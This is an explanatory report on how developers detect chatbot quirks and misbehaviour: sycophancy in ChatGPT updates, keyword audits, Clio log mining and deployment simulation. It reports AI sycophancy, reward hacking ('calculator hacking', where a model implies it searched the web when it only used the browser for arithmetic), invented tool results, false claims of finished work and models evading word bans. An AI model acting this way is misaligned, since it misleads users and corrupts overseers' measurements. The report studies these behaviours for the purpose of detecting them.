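The next large wave of complaints was about the opposite problem. GPT‑5, which replaced GPT‑4o in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly* describes users' dismay at the sudden removal of older models and complaints about weaker results in mathematics and writing. A company that responded only to the loudest complaints would have made ChatGPT colder in April, then reversed that change in August.

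OpenAI made better use of a complaint in the goblin case. Users' remarks about overfamiliarity and one researcher's hunch were vague, but they led to the word count that first revealed the habit of mentioning goblins.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would treat personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

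- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- add the opt-in "alpha" phase for volunteers in some cases;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Its earlier post had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities.

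OpenAI soon added tests for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT‑4o to 0.052 for the main GPT‑5 chat model. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI also found that sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying ones. This improved on the April test because OpenAI was now measuring how often the model flattered people as well as whether they liked the model.

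OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT‑5. If the same grader produced the test results, the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader. The live figures are relative, so they don't show how many answers were still sycophantic.

OpenAI has continued to add measurements. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduces new sets of test conversations, including one on emotional reliance. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a 2026 system card, estimates how often the model would break content rules in real traffic. These tests cover risks OpenAI had already identified, so a model with a new verbal tic could pass all of them.

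OpenAI has also announced small style changes more openly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) covers a February update that made GPT‑5.2 Instant's tone more measured, which Altman called "Not a huge change". OpenAI announced several revisions to GPT‑5.5 Instant after releasing it in May 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here*. One was meant to produce fewer long or bullet-heavy answers. These announcements keep users better informed, but they suggest that OpenAI still settles much of a model's style after release.

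The promise to block launches is harder to judge. The GPT‑5 card gives sycophancy scores without a pass mark, so readers can't tell what score would have stopped the release. Its live data come from A/B tests, so readers can't use them to judge the alpha phase. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

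Letting users choose a personality gave them more control over ChatGPT's manner, as OpenAI had promised, but training one of the personalities, Nerdy, unexpectedly produced the reward that favoured goblins.

### The case for trusting the ratings

OpenAI's decision in April 2025 was arguably less foolish than it looks. Hundreds of millions of people in very different cultures use ChatGPT, and a small team in San Francisco has no special authority over how it should talk to them. The Model Behavior team had itself helped turn ChatGPT from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. If users then wanted more warmth than the team did, it is not obvious that the team's taste should prevail.

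The testers' judgment also looks better in hindsight than one case can justify. The public knows about this launch because their doubts proved right, but doesn't know how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If they object to half of all releases, one correct warning is weak evidence that managers should defer to them.

A controlled study supports part of this argument. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic version, and those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best. Feeling understood is a real benefit, and these people had tried the alternatives, though only for three turns each.

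The same result means that 45.4% preferred another version, so it does not support making flattery the default for everyone. More importantly, people can sincerely like an answer that leaves them worse off, so ratings are good evidence of what people enjoy but not of effects they cannot see. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic answers highly while becoming less willing to make amends, and they could not have known from their own conversations that a different model would have affected them differently.

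This objection is much weaker for a harmless tic. If people still like the goblins after several weeks, and those who don't can switch them off, a tester's distaste is a poor reason to remove them. Testers' doubts are a better reason to measure something before launch. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI could have delayed HH for a few days and collected several hundred answers from HH and GG to the same personal questions. People who did not know which model wrote each answer could then have marked the unearned praise.

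## Counting words: keyword audits and vocabulary comparison

A keyword audit counts chosen words in a model's answers and compares their rates with a baseline. OpenAI confirmed the goblin habit this way. A short program can search a million answers in minutes, far more than any tester could read. The method requires only the model's text, so outsiders can use it too.

### The procedure

The auditor first collects answers from the new model and a baseline to compare them with. The cleanest baseline is an earlier model's answers to the same prompts, because differences in vocabulary then can't come from what people asked. If both models overuse a word, this comparison won't reveal it, but a comparison with human text can, provided the text is the same kind of writing. Comparing a chatbot's recipes with newspaper articles, for example, would flag "simmer" as overused, even though the word is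 common in human recipes too.

Next, the auditor decides what to count (does "lighthouses" count as "lighthouse"?), runs the search and converts the totals into rates. In this invented audit, no answer contains the word twice:

| | Old model | New model | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Total words | 2.5 million | 4 million | 1.6 |
| Uses of "lighthouse" | 50 | 240 | 4.8 |
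| Uses per million words | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| Share of answers with the word | 0.5% | 2.4% | 4.8 |

The new model uses "lighthouse" three times as often per word. It also writes longer answers, so a reader sees the word nearly five times as often. An auditor studying the model's preferences would use the rate per million words, while one studying what users notice would use the share of answers that contain the word.

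The last step is to read the examples. Suppose 40 of the old model's uses of "lighthouse" and 45 of the new model's appear in answers about real lighthouses. That leaves 10 stray uses from the old model and 195 from the new one, an almost twentyfold rise. Including the legitimate uses made the rise look much smaller. A count alone could also have wrongly put "frog" on OpenAI's list of tics, because OpenAI found that most uses of the word in its training data were legitimate.

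### Choosing the words or counting them all

Auditing a chosen list of words works only if someone suspects the right word. OpenAI's list included "goblin" because a researcher had noticed the word a few times and asked for it to be added. An auditor with no suspicions could borrow a list from published research. *Delving Into PubMed Records*, a study of medical writing, lists "commendable", "meticulous", "intricate" and "realm" as words that early studies linked to language models. But a borrowed list reflects the habits of older models, and this one would have missed "goblin".

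The alternative is to count every word in both collections and rank the words by how much their use has changed. This can turn up "goblin" even if nobody thought to look for it. But ranking by percentage rise fills the top of the list with rare words whose counts are mostly due to chance.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and ranked words by percentage increase in use. "Nuanced" came first, rising 8,342%, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The baseline text was about 2.3 million words long, so 0.6 per million means only one or two uses, and one more could have roughly halved the percentage. "Nuanced" still belongs on the list, since the other version used it more than 100 times. But "radar" also made the top ten, because several prompts were about radar and only one version kept to the subject.

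### The smoothed log-odds ratio

A common remedy comes from *Fightin' Words* (2008), in which the political scientists Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn looked for the words that best separated Democratic from Republican speeches in the US Senate. Their method adds some imaginary uses of each word to both collections, so that no count is zero, and then takes account of how uncertain each comparison is. For each word:

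smoothed count = actual uses + imaginary uses

odds = smoothed count ÷ (all actual and imaginary words − smoothed count)

log-odds ratio = ln(odds in new text) − ln(odds in old text)

standard error ≈ √(1 / smoothed count in new text + 1 / smoothed count in old text)

z = log-odds ratio ÷ standard error

Suppose each model has written 10,000 words, and the auditor adds one imaginary use of each of 1,000 different words to both sides. The new model used "lighthouse" 11 times and the old one twice, so the smoothed counts are 12 and 3:

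log-odds ratio = ln(12 / 10,988) − ln(3 / 10,997) ≈ 1.39

standard error ≈ √(1/12 + 1/3) ≈ 0.65

z ≈ 2.1

The table adds two more words. Its last column uses a different set of imaginary counts.

| Word | New uses | Old uses | Log-odds ratio | z, equal imaginary counts | z, realistic imaginary counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 11 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| zither | 3 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
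| the | 619 | 499 | 0.23 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

"Zither" has the same log-odds ratio as "lighthouse", but a lower z-score because it was used only three times. Ranking words by percentage increase would have put "zither" first, because its increase from zero is infinite.

With equal imaginary counts, "the" has the highest z, although it became only about a quarter more common. Monroe and colleagues reduced this problem by making the imaginary counts proportional to each word's frequency in a larger body of text. For the last column, the auditor adds 100,000 imaginary words, including 5,500 uses of "the", two of "lighthouse" and half a use of "zither", and "lighthouse" then comes first. But so much imaginary text can also hide a slight but real change in a common word.

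The formula treats every use of a word as separate evidence. If all 11 uses of "lighthouse" came from one story about a lighthouse keeper, the z of 2.1 would be far too high. Counting the answers that contain the word, instead of its total uses, largely avoids this problem.

### Thousands of false alarms

By the usual 5% standard, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a real difference. But that standard allows one false alarm in every 20 tests. If an auditor tests 50,000 words and the two models don't differ at all, about 2,500 words will seem to have changed:

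50,000 × 0.05 = 2,500

The z of 2.1 for "lighthouse" would therefore be reasonable evidence if the auditor had chosen the word in advance, but almost worthless if the auditor had found it by searching through 50,000 words.

The strictest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each word must pass at a significance level of one in a million, or a z of about 4.9. This makes false alarms very unlikely, but it also makes a rare quirk very unlikely to be found. It is more practical to use one batch of answers to find candidates and a fresh batch to test them. Of 2,500 false alarms, about 125 would pass the second test by luck, and about half of those can be discarded because they moved in opposite directions in the two batches. That leaves about 60 words, few enough for someone to read examples of each.

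With enough text, the problem is different, because thousands of words really have changed in frequency and most of those changes are uninteresting. Researchers studying "delve" had this problem.

### How researchers tracked down "delve"

By early 2024, people on social media had noticed that "delve" and "intricate" were suddenly common in scientific papers. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched systematically for such words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They compared each word's rate in 2020 with its rate in 2024 and found that about 7,300 words had become significantly more common. Many of these increases had an obvious explanation. "Omicron", for example, is the name of a Covid variant.

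The researchers worked down from the word with the largest percentage increase, skipping any whose rise had an obvious cause, until they had 50 words. They then had ChatGPT‑3.5 summarise about 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. The new abstracts covered the same research as the originals, so differences in topic could not explain differences in wording. ChatGPT overused 21 of the 50 words. It did not overuse "mash", although the word's use in real abstracts had increased tenfold. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. The comparison over time and the comparison with ChatGPT's abstracts make a much stronger case together than either does alone, but the list of 21 is not complete, since the researchers stopped at 50 candidates.

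In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) took 15.1 million abstracts and measured the share that contained each of 26,657 words. For each word, they extended a straight line through its 2021 and 2022 shares to 2024 and compared that prediction with the actual share. They used no model-written samples.

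They used two measures of excess. The ratio of actual to expected frequency picks out rare words, such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The difference between the two frequencies picks out common words, such as "potential", whose share of abstracts was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. By these measures, 454 words were unusually frequent in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. Counting forms of the same word together, such as "delve", "delves" and "delving", reduces the figures to 343 and 180.

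The researchers then sorted the words by hand into subject words and style words. Nearly all the excess words of the pandemic were subject words, such as "respiratory", while nearly all those of 2024 were style words, such as "notably". This distinction is useful in any audit, because a change in what people ask about rarely makes "notably" more common. It would have been less decisive in the goblin case, because "goblin" is a style word in a metaphor and a subject word in a fairy tale.

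### Did human raters teach models these words?

Word counts can also help trace a habit to a stage of training. In their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward gave two versions of Llama the first halves of 9,853 abstracts and asked them to continue. One version had only been pretrained, while the other had also been trained further, including on people's preferences between answers. The later version used 814 words significantly more often, and 813 of these were also more common in its text than in the real second halves. This suggests that something in the later training caused the overuse, but it doesn't show that the preference training did.

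To test the preferences directly, the researchers had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts and formed 30 pairs in which one version contained far more of the suspect words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters from poorer countries. Nearly half failed the quality checks. The rest chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

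A preference that small could still matter, since training applies it repeatedly. But the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received more than 100 ratings. A second analysis accounts for this, and its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points. That puts the result only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

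People did not always prefer the wordier version, choosing it only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". In a smaller experiment in their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward found that people in India also disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. The researchers suspect that some participants had learned to associate the word with AI. If so, a word that raters once rewarded may now lower an answer's score, and later feedback could teach a model to avoid it.

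### Stock phrases and characters called Elara

Some habits show up better in names and phrases than in ordinary single words. For *Antislop* (2025), Paech, Roush and colleagues had several open models write 2,000 pieces of fiction each. They divided the frequency of each word and each two- or three-word phrase by its frequency in human text. Google's gemma‑3‑12b used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. With small words such as "the" removed, the phrase "heart hammered ribs" appeared at 1,192 times the human rate.

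These ratios are large partly because the baseline frequencies are tiny, as with the rare name Elara. The researchers compared phrases with human fiction from Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, but they compared single words with a general list of word frequencies. "Shimmered" would be more common in anyone's fiction than in general text, so part of its ratio of 2,882 reflects the genre. The phrase ratios are therefore better evidence of a quirk, even though they are smaller.

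Each family of models had its own favourites. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues tested how distinctive such preferences are. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude, and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each to identify which model had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time on the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

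Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each answer into random order. Much of the difference between the models is therefore in which words they use and how often, which a word count records. But accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers, so many clues remain even when the vocabulary changes. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites similar results from research on authorship.

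A developer could train such a classifier on the old and new versions of its own model to check whether the style had changed, and it would almost always find a difference. When Sun and colleagues compared models from one family that differed only in size, the classifier told any two apart with 63% to 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The developer would still have to count words or read answers to find out how the versions differ and whether the difference matters.

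### When the baseline moves

Word rates also change for reasons unrelated to models. In the abstracts that Kobak and colleagues studied, "ebola" was 9.9 times as common as expected in 2015, and "zika" was 40.4 times as common as expected in 2017. Chatbot traffic presumably varies with the season too. Questions about Halloween would lead to more mentions of goblins every October, so a quirk that began in November might look smaller when compared with October. Running both models on the same prompts removes this problem, and comparing them on live traffic in the same week reduces it.

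Human text also changes because people use models to write it. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated how common this is in nearly 1.2 million open-access papers. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. The 17-point gap suggests that a model had helped with at least 17% of abstracts. The true share must be larger, because some model-edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway.

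Call the share of model-assisted abstracts β. If the word appears in a share h of unassisted abstracts and a share m of assisted ones, its overall share q is:

q = (1 − β) × h + β × m

Solving for β gives (q − h) / (m − h). Nobody knows m, but it can't exceed 1, so:

β ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 25%

The researchers raised the estimate to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by searching for any of a large set of marker words instead of one. For abstracts from 2024, their method gives 31%, compared with 13.5% from the simple gap used by Kobak and colleagues.

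The estimate assumes that, without models, people would have continued along the old trend for three years. It would be too high if some people picked up models' words, and too low if others began avoiding them. Holzwarth and colleagues say they don't know which effect is stronger, but expect both to be small compared with direct editing by models. In a publisher's survey from mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents said they used language models for writing, which makes the result plausible.

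Recent papers make a poor human baseline for auditing a model because models may have written some of the text. Suppose people use a word 10 times per million words and a model uses it 100 times. If the model wrote half of the baseline text, the baseline rises to 55, and the model appears to overuse the word by a factor of 1.8 instead of 10. Text from before 2022 avoids this problem, but it becomes more dated every year and won't cover new subjects.

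### What happens after a word is banned

Developers who find an overused word may want to suppress it. Paech and colleagues built a tool that checks a model's text as the model generates it. When a banned phrase appears, the tool goes back to where the phrase began, makes that opening less likely, and has the model try again. At less than full strength, the tool still allows a banned word when no other word will do, such as "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries.

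A model that can't use a blocked word may overuse another instead. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work in which models got around bans with small spelling changes or related forms of the same word. If a story model can't write "Elara" and always names the princess Freya instead, readers gain little. The tool also slows the model down considerably, so the researchers developed a training method that builds the suppression into the model. It promotes several alternatives at once, such as Nadia, Freya and Isolde, which might also keep a single substitute from becoming overused. OpenAI may have been thinking of substitutes when it wrote the Codex instruction, which covered all other animals and creatures as well as goblins.

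Counting the banned words can't show whether other words have replaced them. The developer would have to compare the whole vocabulary again after the change, with the earlier version as the baseline.

The same experiments provide unusually direct evidence that benchmarks miss style. The researchers trained gemma‑3‑12b to avoid 8,000 overused words and phrases, which reduced its use of them by 83%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 88.8% to 88.9%, and its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, went from 59.0% to 59.2%. However, versions trained on shorter lists lost up to about three points on MMLU.

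More surprisingly, scores on a test of writing quality also barely changed. GPT‑5 graded the stories with a rubric that covered repetition, and the average went from 67.8 to 67.5 out of 100. One possible reason is that a phrase like "heart hammering against his ribs" is acceptable in a single story and becomes tiresome only after a reader has seen it in several.

### Sentence patterns and tone

Some of the most recognisable chatbot habits are sentence patterns with no fixed vocabulary. For example, "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation" denies one thing to assert something grander. An auditor can search for this pattern with a template that accepts any words in the gaps. Paech and colleagues did this and found "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often in some models' text as in human writing.

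*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compares how often three sizes of Claude and human writers use epanorthosis, a pattern of self-correction, in seven kinds of text. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2. Boggia therefore measures overuse separately for each genre, by dividing the model's rate by the human rate, and argues that a developer should aim for a ratio of 1 instead of trying to eliminate the pattern.

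The results are tentative. Seven tests at the 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive, and Boggia acknowledges that neither difference would remain significant after correcting for this. The human speeches also include some by Jefferson and Lincoln, so the differences may reflect nineteenth-century language as much as human authorship.

A more basic problem is that the search makes many mistakes, especially on human text. Boggia checked an Italian version of the program against passages that two people had labelled. The passages it flagged were correct 82% of the time in model text but only 17% of the time in human text, because people often write "not" and "but" without correcting themselves.

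If the English version were equally uneven, the true rates in speeches would be about 27 for the models and 2.5 for people, a ratio of nearly 11 instead of 2.2. In informal answers, they would be 1.1 and 1.4, and most of the difference would disappear. These figures are only an illustration, because they ignore the cases the program missed, but they show how much a conclusion can depend on reading the matches. Even reading them may not give a firm answer, since the two people who labelled the passages often disagreed.

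Tone is even harder to detect by counting words. ChatGPT's old and new answers about dating offer the same unrequested comfort, first as "You're not broken" and then as "Not a personal failure". The only word these phrases share is "not", which is much too common to be worth searching for.

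## Mining usage logs and replaying real conversations

Developers can have a language model read stored conversations and record how the assistant behaved, because it can recognise a comforting tone however it is worded. This usage-log mining needs no invented prompts, since users have already supplied their own questions, settings and long exchanges. However, a new model has no logs until the public is using it. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by having the unreleased model respond to old conversations.

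### From conversations to groups

Popular chatbots produce far more conversations than people could read, and many of them are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system of the same name, built by Anthropic, deals with both problems.

Suppose a user asks for help with a toast for his sister Anna's wedding in Leeds. A model reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. It might answer "write a wedding toast". Clio converts this answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. K-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The toast might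 end up in the same group as retirement speeches and eulogies.

Next, a model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a further check removes any summary that still reveals private details. Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from "Writing assistance" down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy".

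Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To measure its accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but the test did not cover the assistant's style.

Grouping conversations can reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows. In one group, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the network. Grouping might expose a verbal tic in the same way.

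However, the usual question, which is about the user's task, would probably miss a tic. If a model compares things to lighthouses in one answer out of 500, the summaries will still read "debug a Python script" or "plan a week of meals". The analyst would have to ask about the assistant instead, for example, "What unusual comparison, if any, does the assistant make?" The lighthouse comparisons might then form their own group. The analyst could ask this question without knowing about the lighthouses, but would have to suspect that the quirk is a comparison.

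An analyst who already suspects a quirk can mark the conversations that contain it and see which groups they fall into. Tamkin and colleagues did this with conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged, and found that the classifiers often flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The same method could show whether mentions of goblins are concentrated in certain subjects, much as OpenAI's breakdown by personality showed that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality.

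Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviours and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Its summaries may also be too broad, or wrong about sarcasm and slang. They recommend treating its results as leads to investigate.

### Comparing the manner of three Claude models

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analyzes usage logs to study how a model answers. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users brought Claude a subjective task, such as deciding whether to take a job. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models and 20 languages.

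An earlier study had listed 3,307 values that Claude expressed, and the researchers merged these by hand into 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers used a statistical method to find values that tended to appear together, which gave four scales: deference to caution, warmth to rigor, depth to brevity, and candor to execution. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, to separate the model's behaviour from its users' requests.

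Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth, deference and brevity, and was distinctive for its humour and for mirroring the user's tone. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth, and was more likely to warn of risks unprompted. Opus 4.6 tended to get straight to the point. These findings match what users and Anthropic's staff had said about the models, which suggests that the labels reflect real differences between them.

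The differences are small, though. On the scale from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one only about 61% of the time. With about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of each model's average is about 0.003 standard deviations, so log analysis can detect shifts far too small for a tester to notice.

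Claude's responses also varied by language. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. Testing only in English would not reveal these differences. Anthropic doesn't yet know which features of its training data cause them, or how many of them are desirable.

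The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, and they don't directly measure verbal tics, which aren't values. A model that began to mention goblins might move slightly towards the warmth end of its scale, which includes playfulness, but its profile wouldn't show that it was mentioning goblins. The method is better suited to detecting flattery. Anthropic proposes profiling a model before and after release to catch unexpected shifts, which might have given OpenAI a measurement to consider alongside its testers' unease in April 2025.

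### Privacy and the problem of checking

A keyword audit ends with reading the examples, which privacy rules can make impossible. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside teams each study about 250,000 conversations through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. A researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researcher saw only the resulting categories and their percentages. The results depended on how the question was worded, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could compare the categories with the conversations.

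The outside teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before running them on Claude's traffic. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Each new set of results needed a privacy review, so the teams could not revise a question many times over several weeks, as Anthropic's own staff can.

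A team from the University of Oxford reported an early result that people tended to be more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric. The logs alone can't show whether people enjoy an eccentric model or Claude is more eccentric with people who are already enjoying an odd conversation.

Removing names doesn't guarantee privacy either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from up to 65% of invented medical chats in a local copy of Clio, although an audit of the pilot had not identified any users. Anthropic also switches off Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check when investigating abuse, so that a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

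### Replaying the same openings

Comparing one release with the next in the logs has another weakness, because the users and their questions change as well as the model. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT week by week and found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI also changed system prompts during those periods, which could explain some of the weekly variation. A rise after a launch may therefore have little to do with the new model.

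Deployment simulation avoids much of this problem by giving the new model conversations that the old one has already answered. It has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
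3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Add any important discoveries to the list, write a grading prompt for each item, and freeze the prompts. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the model's real answers and compare the rates with the forecasts.

Freezing the graders matters because a stricter grader after release would make misbehaviour seem to rise even if the model behaved exactly as forecast.

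Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four ChatGPT models from GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.4. They used GPT‑5 Thinking as the grader and tracked 20 categories of misconduct, such as hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task.

### How well the forecasts did

OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" predicted the direction of only seven of the 13 large changes in harmful content. The simulation got 12 right and missed only the rise in sexual content with GPT‑5.2.

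The simulation's lead is smaller than it looks, because three of its five extra successes concerned extremist content, where the challenging prompts gave no direction. Without those cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Neither method was much use for smaller changes, since the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the challenging prompts in nine.

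Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT‑5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT‑5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT‑5.4 | GPT‑5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
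| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is impressive because the simulation predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. Across the three forecast releases, OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 might be 15 or 6.7. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misconduct are hundreds of times as common as others, so the correlation can be high if forecasts get their order roughly right, even if they miss a large change in one of them.

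The researchers also compared the simulation with the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay where it was under GPT‑5.2. For a forecast rate p, and k flagged answers out of n, they calculated a penalty:

penalty = −[k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)] / n

A forecast is penalised more when it gave the actual count a lower probability. Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation did slightly worse than assuming no change. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

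This depends partly on how much each behaviour changed. The simulation came closer than a prediction of "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine, because "no change" is hard to beat when little has changed. Developers care most about the large changes, but they don't know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

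The timing also weakens the test a little. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT‑5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. They had not yet looked at the real rates, so the second set was still blind, but it was not entirely pre-release. They later corrected errors in two of the comparison figures and published the new results, which were less flattering to their simulation because both rival methods looked better.

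### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT‑5.1, is the study's best example of a new behaviour, though the study's forecast for it was the least accurate. Suppose someone asks for 15% of an £84 restaurant bill. The model uses its browser tool to multiply 84 by 0.15, then carries on as if it had searched the web. The answer, £12.60, is correct, so a benchmark that checks only the number would give full marks.

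OpenAI classes this behavior as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward during training without doing what the developer wanted. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe GPT‑5.1 as having learned to use search superficially. Like the goblin habit, this behavior came from training, nobody asked for it, and ordinary scores could miss it. But it also misleads the user about where an answer came from, so OpenAI had a stronger reason to look for it.

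A simulation can expose such behaviour even if the old conversations contain no trace of it, because GPT‑5 wrote the earlier answers but GPT‑5.1 writes the new one. If the sample includes enough everyday sums, GPT‑5.1 will sometimes use the browser to do them. The automated audit doesn't need a grader written for that behaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulation of GPT‑5.1, it found calculator hacking.

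They did this after the release, so the result shows only that the audit would have caught the behaviour. It is also a single success with a fairly common behaviour, which the researchers call limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. According to OpenAI, the audits of GPT‑5.4's real conversations and of simulated answers from GPT‑5.6 Sol found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is encouraging only if the audits would have detected one.

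Even after calculator hacking was on the list, the simulation underestimated how often it would occur. The forecast for GPT‑5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At those rates, a simulation of 200,000 answers would contain about three cases instead of 70. The forecast also implied a decline from GPT‑5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled between the two models.

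To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT‑5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and the openings were the same as in actual use, so any remaining gap had to come from chance or from differences between the simulation and the product. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that their system for generating answers differed from the one that served the public, and say they have since fixed that. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

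### Later releases and coding agents

In July 2026, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT‑5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT‑5.5, rather than with real use. If the simulations exaggerate a behaviour equally in both models, the exaggeration largely cancels out. From this comparison, OpenAI forecast about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty in the new model, and found no calculator hacking.

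The final step, checking the forecasts after release, has been hard to keep up. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT‑5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much. When GPT‑5.5 replayed its own conversations in the new version of the simulation, the median error was again a factor of 1.5, and several of the gaps were too large to attribute to chance.

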